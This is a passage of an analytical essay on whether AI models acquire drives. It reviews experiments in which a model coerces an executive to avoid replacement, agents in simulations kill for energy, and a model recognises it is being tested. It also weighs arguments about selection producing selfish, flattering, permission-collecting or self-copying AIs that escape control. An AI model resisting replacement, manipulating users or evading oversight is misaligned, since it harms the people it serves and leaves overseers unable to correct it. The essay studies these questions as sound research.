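The same team tested whether emotions affect how a model reacts to a threat. In their scenario, the model works for a fictional company that is about to replace it with another AI, and it can stop this by wronging the executive in charge. Without steering, it did so in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%.

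The scenario comes from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, who found that models from every developer they tested sometimes did something similar. People disagree about what such results mean. A threatened AI with a deadline and a chance to save itself is a familiar plot, so the model may only be continuing the story plausibly. In one desperate run, the model wrote "It's my only chance to survive," a line that would fit in a thriller.

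Sofroniew and colleagues reply that we shouldn't dismiss this behaviour as just playing a character. A language model does all its work by playing the assistant, so whatever the character does, the model actually does. If the same model controlled a real company's email, the executive would be just as badly off even if the model were acting out a story. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, though it doesn't show that the model has a lasting wish to survive.

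The model's behavior also doesn't look purely strategic. If it resisted only because replacement would stop it from achieving its goal, its mood should matter little, since steering left the facts of the scenario unchanged. (Steering might change how dangerous the model thinks the situation is, which would complicate this argument.) A little anger made the model more likely to coerce the executive, but a lot of anger made it retaliate in a way that gave up its bargaining position. An agent that retaliated only as a means to an end would not do that, though an angry person might.

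These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would behave like this in real use. The researchers had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never misbehaved. The final version may have behaved well because later training removed the tendency, or only because it recognised the test.

### Life and death on a grid

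Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a simulated world, a 30 × 30 grid where they could find food, move, share energy, reproduce and kill one another. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still. The researchers told each agent that it would die when its energy ran out, but didn't tell it to stay alive.

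In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a patch of poison and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) | Went into the poison |
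|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami concluded that the models had picked up survival instincts from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. The table only weakly supports this. A survival instinct should make an agent both more willing to kill for energy and less willing to walk into poison, but only GPT-4o clearly showed both tendencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time yet always went into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away.

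Avoiding the poison isn't clear evidence of a drive either. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also hold back if it expected to die on the way. The agents that always went ahead averaged only about seven squares north, compared with 13 or 14 on a safe route, so they may well have died before reaching the treasure.

GPT-4o attacked far less often when the sentence about a game was included. Masumori and Ikegami took this as a sign that the attacks without it reflected a real instinct, since nobody needs to kill to survive a game. But the energy, the rules and the consequences for the agent were the same in both versions. It seems at least as likely that the sentence changed the kind of story GPT-4o was continuing, from a struggle for survival to a friendly pastime. The difference might also be due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six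 trials per model. With so few, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

In later simulations, too, behaviour depended heavily on instructions. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small models energy that they used up with every word they generated. At the standard rate, 1,000 words or word fragments used 30 units for the smallest models and 45 for the largest. The models gained energy by answering exam questions and shut down if they ran out. When the researchers told each agent to maximise its own energy, the agents sometimes gave one another self-serving advice, but they rarely chose sabotage, even when it took little energy. When told to maximise the group's total energy, agents donated energy to revive others, and some donors shut down as a result.

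Hansen and colleagues also told their agents to survive, so the study can't show whether the models would have tried to survive without that instruction, but it does show that a shared goal could outweigh it. Human parents and soldiers also give up their lives for others, but unlike the agents, they don't do so because someone changed one sentence in their instructions.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a feud, in a simulation where agents know how much energy and time they have left. One agent repeatedly took energy from another, and the conflict escalated. The thief then moved on, while its victim kept watching for further attacks. This was a single episode, and watching a known thief is sensible whether or not the victim feels resentment.

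### Retaliation and cooperation in repeated games

Repeated games provide much more data on retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but a player who expects many rounds may do better by cooperating and punishing defection.

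In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play only once. The models were trained on broadly similar human writing, so the text alone can't explain this range. Which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

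The differences between companies don't last, either. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) described Google's Gemini models as ruthless players that retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result. Affonso found that cooperation in Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. In OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, though it was 48.4% in the larger GPT-5.4. An instinct to retaliate that came straight from human text should be more stable than this. More likely, a model learns many ways to play from the text, and later training makes some of them more common.

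Part of the apparent retaliation was habit. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted opponents with a known reputation and a face that showed emotion. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 cooperated less with opponents who had a bad reputation or looked pleased after exploiting them, much as people do. But they also failed to cooperate consistently in the "harmony game", where cooperating always earns more. Newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) almost always cooperated in that game. They still responded to how an opponent played but relied less on facial expressions.

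*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar habit in the opposite direction. When the researchers swapped the rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Mistral Nemo kept cooperating almost every time without examining the new rewards. GPT-4o changed its play, but in its reasoning it recognised the game as the prisoner's dilemma and got some of the new rewards wrong. Both models had been trained on so much text about the prisoner's dilemma that they partly played the standard version.

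The last round of a repeated game is a good test for a standing motive, because nobody can reward or punish a player afterward. A player who cooperates only to benefit in later rounds should stop. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly always in the first round and 56.9% of the time in the last. Human cooperation usually falls to between 10% and 20%, so neither model was simply copying people.

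Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, though he accepts that they may just not have applied the logic of the last round. If he is right, the best candidate for a drive in these experiments is a desire to cooperate.

### How to interpret these results

The simplest interpretation is that a model plays a character and the character has motives. This fits the fact that the model uses emotion vectors for any speaker, and that adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect even though they made up only about 1% of the training text. It also explains why one sentence about a game can change a model's behavior so much. It implies that human drives are available to every language model without belonging to any one of them, and that a model will act on them when its role seems to require it.

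Heylighen thinks language models have something a little more stable, which he calls "acquired preferences". They have learned from text and from people's ratings to consistently favour some outcomes over others. But these preferences don't come from a drive, because the model has no body or metabolism to keep going and does nothing between prompts. He points out that if a conversation seems to upset a model, deleting the record of it removes every trace of the upset.

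That difference from human beings matters less for an AI agent that works for days and keeps notes, because the notes can affect its later behaviour roughly as a lasting mood affects a person's. Heylighen also expects models to pick up ethical behaviour from text. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation. However, novels and histories also describe much wrongdoing, and the tests of resistance to replacement show that a suitable plot can make a harmful continuation quite likely.

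Boudry goes further and argues that models have nothing at stake and so only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love. He contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which hold in every context, with the narrow and temporary goals of software. The results from the simulated worlds support this contrast, because the agents' behaviour depended so much on the wording of their instructions.

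But "appearance" could mean either that the model gains nothing from deceiving people or that nothing inside it corresponds to the motive it displays. The first may well be true, but the steering experiments are evidence against the second. Steering the model toward desperation made it cheat more often, even when its explanation showed no sign of desperation. Boudry himself accepts that a good enough imitation of a deceptive person could be worrying.

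Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns that affect a model's behaviour much as an emotion affects a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. By the same reasoning, a pattern that made a model seek status in all sorts of situations would work as a drive, even though the model got it from novels instead of natural selection. This approach seems the most useful for anyone who has to deal with the model. Experiments so far show patterns that can work this way for a while in particular situations, but not one that persists across all of them.

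### Tests that could settle more of it

Some of these interpretations predict different results. If a model only plays a character, its motives should change with its role. Researchers could give one model the same task in three roles, as an assistant, a medieval king and an unnamed program, and compare how strongly it guards its resources. It should guard them about equally in every role if it has a lasting motive to do so, but much more strongly as the king if it is imitating a character.

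An experiment could also remove cues to familiar plots. In the grid world, the words "die", "attack" and "kill" suggest a story about survival. The researchers tried softer wording for the attack and got similar results, but they kept the threat of death. A stricter version would describe energy as a number in a column and death as having no further turns. If the attacks then stopped, the model had probably been responding to the story. Continued attacks would be harder to explain as imitation, although the model might still have worked out that staying in the game was useful.

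To tell a drive from a means to an end, an experimenter would have to make the thing an agent seeks no longer useful to it. For example, an agent could finish a job while holding more memory than it needs, with a small penalty for keeping the memory and no further work to come. An agent that wanted memory only for the job should release it. One that kept it despite the penalty would resemble the maze-running network that collected keys it couldn't use, and would come much closer to a human desire for possessions than anything in the simulated worlds.

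None of these tests would show where a motive came from. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment by Tice and colleagues with text about people. Adding stories of revenge would be easier than removing them all, which might also leave the model with a poor understanding of human beings. Researchers could train one model on extra stories about people who take revenge and benefit from it, and another on stories about people in the same situations who don't retaliate. If the first model then retaliated more when it acted as an assistant, stories about people would be a direct source of its vengefulness. If only stories about AIs made a difference, the way people write about machines would matter more than the way they write about themselves.

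## Competition among AI systems as a source of selection

An AI that starts without drives could acquire them later. Developers build on the versions that do well and abandon the rest, companies imitate their rivals, and customers switch to whichever product suits them best. If this is a form of natural selection, it might eventually produce the drives that Yudkowsky thought a designed AI would lack.

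In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish as a result.

### Conditions that almost anything can meet

Hendrycks relied on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection takes place wherever

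- individuals differ from one another (variation),
- later individuals tend to resemble the ones they came from (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and
- some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Browsers differed in their features, each new version kept most of the previous one, and users moved to the browsers they preferred. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

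He thinks AI systems meet the conditions just as easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an AI, so they will adapt their systems in different ways. Developers reuse old designs, data and training methods, so a new model resembles earlier ones even if they train it from scratch. And people adopt some systems much more widely than others.

This is hard to dispute, but the conditions are so broad that they predict very little. Hendrycks also applies them to musical genres and car designs, neither of which has developed a drive for power. He replies that AIs, unlike cars, are agents that can act in the world and adjust their behaviour. That explains why selfishness would be more dangerous in AIs than in cars, but whether selection would make AIs selfish depends on which traits help them spread.

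### Why Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread

Being useful helps an AI spread, and so does merely seeming useful. Hendrycks adds that being hard to switch off helps too. If a company uses two AIs and has built one into its daily operations, it will probably get rid of the other. Influence and resources also help, because an AI that has them can do more for its owner.

He also expects competition to weaken moral limits. Suppose one company tells its marketing agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If it judges the risk well, it will earn more, and other companies will copy it.

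Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, to describe any system that spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over somebody's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human being, and so does a popular spreadsheet program that puts bookkeepers out of work. Hendrycks also says that selfishness doesn't have to involve seeking power or preserving oneself, since a program may spread better by giving its resources to other copies. So even if his argument is correct, it doesn't show that AIs will have a standing desire for rank or possessions.

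He doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Returning favours makes sense for an AI only as long as humans have something to offer. Helping relatives would not benefit us either, because the relatedness in Hamilton's rule is practically zero between a human and a program. It is close to 1 between two copies of the same program, so AIs might evolve to be generous to each other and indifferent to us.

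Sheepdogs work for shepherds even though they are no more closely related to humans than wolves are. Kinship matters when nobody controls the breeding, but a shepherd can breed the helpful dogs regardless of how closely they are related to him.

### Domestication as the better comparison

*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks by Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, centres on this. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. They prefer a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations on several scales and treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves and spread at different rates, but are a marginal case because their copies don't vary.

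| | Strongly Darwinian evolution | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Small, undirected mutations | Deliberate and often large changes |
| Copying | Very accurate, with occasional errors | Practically perfect unless someone makes a change |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | By the surroundings, with no aim | By developers, customers and regulators |

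Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends most on who or what selects among the variations, even if every variation is random. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and produces something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of natural selection to show that AIs will evolve, then drawing a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for blind selection.

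Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argued that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development amounts to natural selection. Competition does limit a breeder's choices, but it pushes the breeder towards whatever customers will pay for. A dairy farmer who would go bankrupt without high-yielding cows has little choice but to breed for yield, and this doesn't make the cows want power. The danger is that selecting for a commercially useful trait might also increase aggression, as breeding hens for eggs could do in crowded cages.

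Domestication does not guarantee safety either. Boudry and Friederich mention dogs bred to fight, and say that an AI bred by an army to kill would be domesticated in their sense, because people would control its reproduction.

Aviation has been cited as evidence that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Passengers can avoid an unsafe airline because crashes are widely reported. But someone whose AI assistant praises a bad business plan may never find out that the praise was unjustified, and may like the assistant better for it. Market pressure will therefore remove faults that customers notice and dislike much more reliably than faults they enjoy.

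Another objection is that an AI might understand what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it were already somewhat selfish, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. This is a good reply to the idea that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but the first trace of selfishness could come from training. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 versions of an AI tend to resist replacement, and that testing exposes nine of them. Deleting those nine reduces the share with this tendency from 1% to about 0.1%, but the one that remains is the one that hides it. If it scores highly on everything else, the developers may choose it as the basis for the next generation.

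### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the journal PNAS. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness test and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection, so the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest.

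The distinction also exists in research on digital evolution. According to *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ordinary evolutionary algorithms keep the population at a fixed size, whereas self-replicating programs must meet certain conditions to survive, and those that last longer tend to leave more copies. Populations of self-replicating programs sometimes die out entirely.

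Tierra, a digital world whose programs compete for memory and processing time, is an example of the second kind. Some of its programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. An evolving AI could likewise be harmful long before it was as intelligent as a person.

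Müller and colleagues don't find the comparison with domestic animals reassuring. Farmers have bred for milk, meat and fur, none of which helps an animal escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI deceive them or evade control.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program is built only to play chess, so more skill doesn't help it understand the people who test it. A language model's general knowledge can help it understand them, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the replacement scenario as a test. Greater ability can therefore make an AI harder to supervise, even if it doesn't make the AI want to escape.

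Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about what happens when no one directs the selection of AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to the breeding of medieval crops and dogs, which involved countless people and no central plan. He adds that people with different tastes will favor different traits in AIs, which makes it less likely that all AIs become selfish.

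His argument works for tastes that differ. Some people want a cautious tax adviser and others a rude comedian, but nearly everyone enjoys praise. Selection by a million separate users can push every assistant in the same direction if those users share a weakness.

### What breeders can see

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and a reply from the original team. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thought the team had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, breeders can evaluate them only by their outward behaviour, like judging a plant by its fruit without knowing its genes. Such an evaluation could easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

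Boudry answered that breeders had always worked like this. For thousands of years people bred dogs without knowing anything about genetics, and they still got the dogs they wanted.

The history is correct, but the comparison underestimates the problem of rare failures. Suppose an AI does something disastrous once in a million tasks. The chance that 10,000 test tasks reveal this is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

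If users then give copies of the AI a billion tasks, about a thousand will end in disaster. A dog breeder can also miss a rare fault, but the fault affects one dog or one litter at a time, while a company can put the same AI in millions of homes within a day. Unlike a dog, an AI might also behave well during a test because it has recognised that it is being tested.

However, "inevitably" is too strong, because Anthropic's experiments with emotion vectors show that researchers can find and change some of the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. This gives AI developers an advantage over medieval dog breeders, although their view of what a model might do is still far from complete.

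The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. Even so, he supports the team's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

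### An assistant that users keep or drop

A company might offer an AI assistant that answers questions and manages its users' email and calendars. Users keep it or switch to a competitor, and the company bases each new version on whatever kept them. The assistant meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because its versions differ, new ones inherit from old ones, and some win more users than others.

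Such selection is slow if it works only through users' choices. Suppose a flattering version keeps 95% of its users each month and a franker one keeps 90%, and both attract new users in proportion to the number they already have. The ratio of the flattering version's users to the franker one's then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, each month. If the flattering version starts with 1% of the market, it needs about seven years to reach half. But a company that notices the difference in a trial can give everyone the flattering version the next day. The company's decision therefore matters much more than the gradual spread, and this supports the comparison with breeding.

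The number of releases also limits what competition can create. A company that releases ten versions a year gets ten rounds of selection, whereas the simulated robots needed at least fifty generations to evolve a simple habit such as keeping their lights off near food. Competition is unlikely to build an elaborate new instinct in so few rounds. But it can quickly strengthen something language models already do, such as flattery, just as breeders strengthened tameness in foxes.

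Usefulness is the most obvious trait that users reward. It requires no desire for power, and an assistant that spent its time scheming would probably be less useful. Users also reward flattery, which is worse for them but is closer to submission than to dominance.

Much of what makes an AI hard to replace may have nothing to do with its motives. For example, the company might store users' notes in a format that no other assistant can read. People would then stay because switching is a nuisance, and the next version would inherit the advantage even if the company replaced the whole neural network. Hendrycks would count this as selfish behaviour, even though only the company has a motive.

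The assistant might also talk users out of leaving. Hendrycks suggests that people will be more likely to protect an AI that pleads not to be turned off. If sad goodbyes make users stay, and the company trains the next version on conversations with users who stayed, the assistant will learn to say them more often. This habit would be a form of self-preservation, but much narrower than a general fear of deletion, because it would appear only when a user tries to leave. The company could remove the habit by rewarding polite farewells.

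Acquisition is a more realistic worry than dominance. An assistant with access to a user's email, calendar and bank account can do more, so users may prefer one that asks for wide access. At first this selects for assistants that ask for access when it is useful. But if each extra permission also makes switching harder, assistants that ask for access they don't need will also keep more users. The result could be a simple habit of collecting permissions, like the maze-running network's habit of collecting keys.

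Little in this market rewards a desire for rank. Rival assistants seldom meet, they can't fight, and they gain nothing from one another's deference. This would change if assistants bargained with one another daily on behalf of their users, remembered who usually gave way, and lost customers when they conceded too much. Most of the conditions that favor a drive for dominance would then exist, even though people still decided which versions to copy.

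### How the assistant could escape its breeders

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) argued that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem unless they can measure it. They proposed checking five properties of a system. The assistant's results would be roughly as follows.

| Property | With breeders in control | In an ecosystem |
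|---|---|---|
| Copying | The company starts every copy | The assistant starts copies itself |
| Lasting inheritance | The company decides which changes to keep | Copies pass on their own instructions, memories and tools |
| Variation | Changes come from the company's training | Copies rewrite themselves or combine with others |
| Selection | Tests and users' choices decide | Getting computing power and avoiding deletion decide |
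| Access | The assistant reaches only what people allow | It can obtain servers and money without permission |

By 2026 researchers had demonstrated parts of this. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Rana and Singh describe an agent that can revise its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay mentioned an agent using OpenAI's models that reportedly broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That would be evidence that an agent can gain access to outside systems, but the comment doesn't describe modified copies competing.

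Copying alone does not lead to evolution. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched three billion random programs in the digital world Avida and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most of these could evolve, but some could not. An assistant that made only perfect copies of itself would cause problems but could not adapt. It could introduce variation by editing itself, although *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly.

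People still controlled most of the selection. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem because its agents modify themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have descendants. They all agree that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution. The assistant is therefore still in a breeder scenario, but two of the barriers around it, those on copying and access, have weakened.

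The HUN-REN Centre's release says that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", because any imperfect control favours the copies that evade it. A simple calculation suggests that this is stricter than necessary. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each escaped copy makes before someone deletes it. If *R* is below 1, the line eventually dies out, after producing an average of

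*R*/(1 − *R*)

further copies. That is one copy if *R* is 0.5 and nine if *R* is 0.9. Suppose that one new copy in a thousand happens to be much harder to delete. About one escape in a thousand would then produce such a copy in the first case, and roughly one in a hundred in the second. Imperfect control can therefore keep the risk low, provided that escapes are rare and defenders delete copies quickly. If *R* rises above 1, the line can keep growing and every attempt at removal favours the copies that survive it.

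Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. But he and Friederich also say that most computer viruses don't evolve, which weakens the comparison, because defenders have mainly had to keep up with human programmers. Boudry's examples from nature are better, since parasites rarely wipe out their host species, though they still make individual hosts ill.

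Escaped copies of the assistant would probably remain helpful at first, because they would descend from a helpful system. Another commenter on Boudry's work noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. But the escaped copies would need computing power to make more copies, and those that obtained more of it, by earning money or breaking into servers, would leave more descendants. An urge to acquire resources could therefore evolve fairly directly. A desire for rank would probably take longer, because it would also need the other conditions for dominance.
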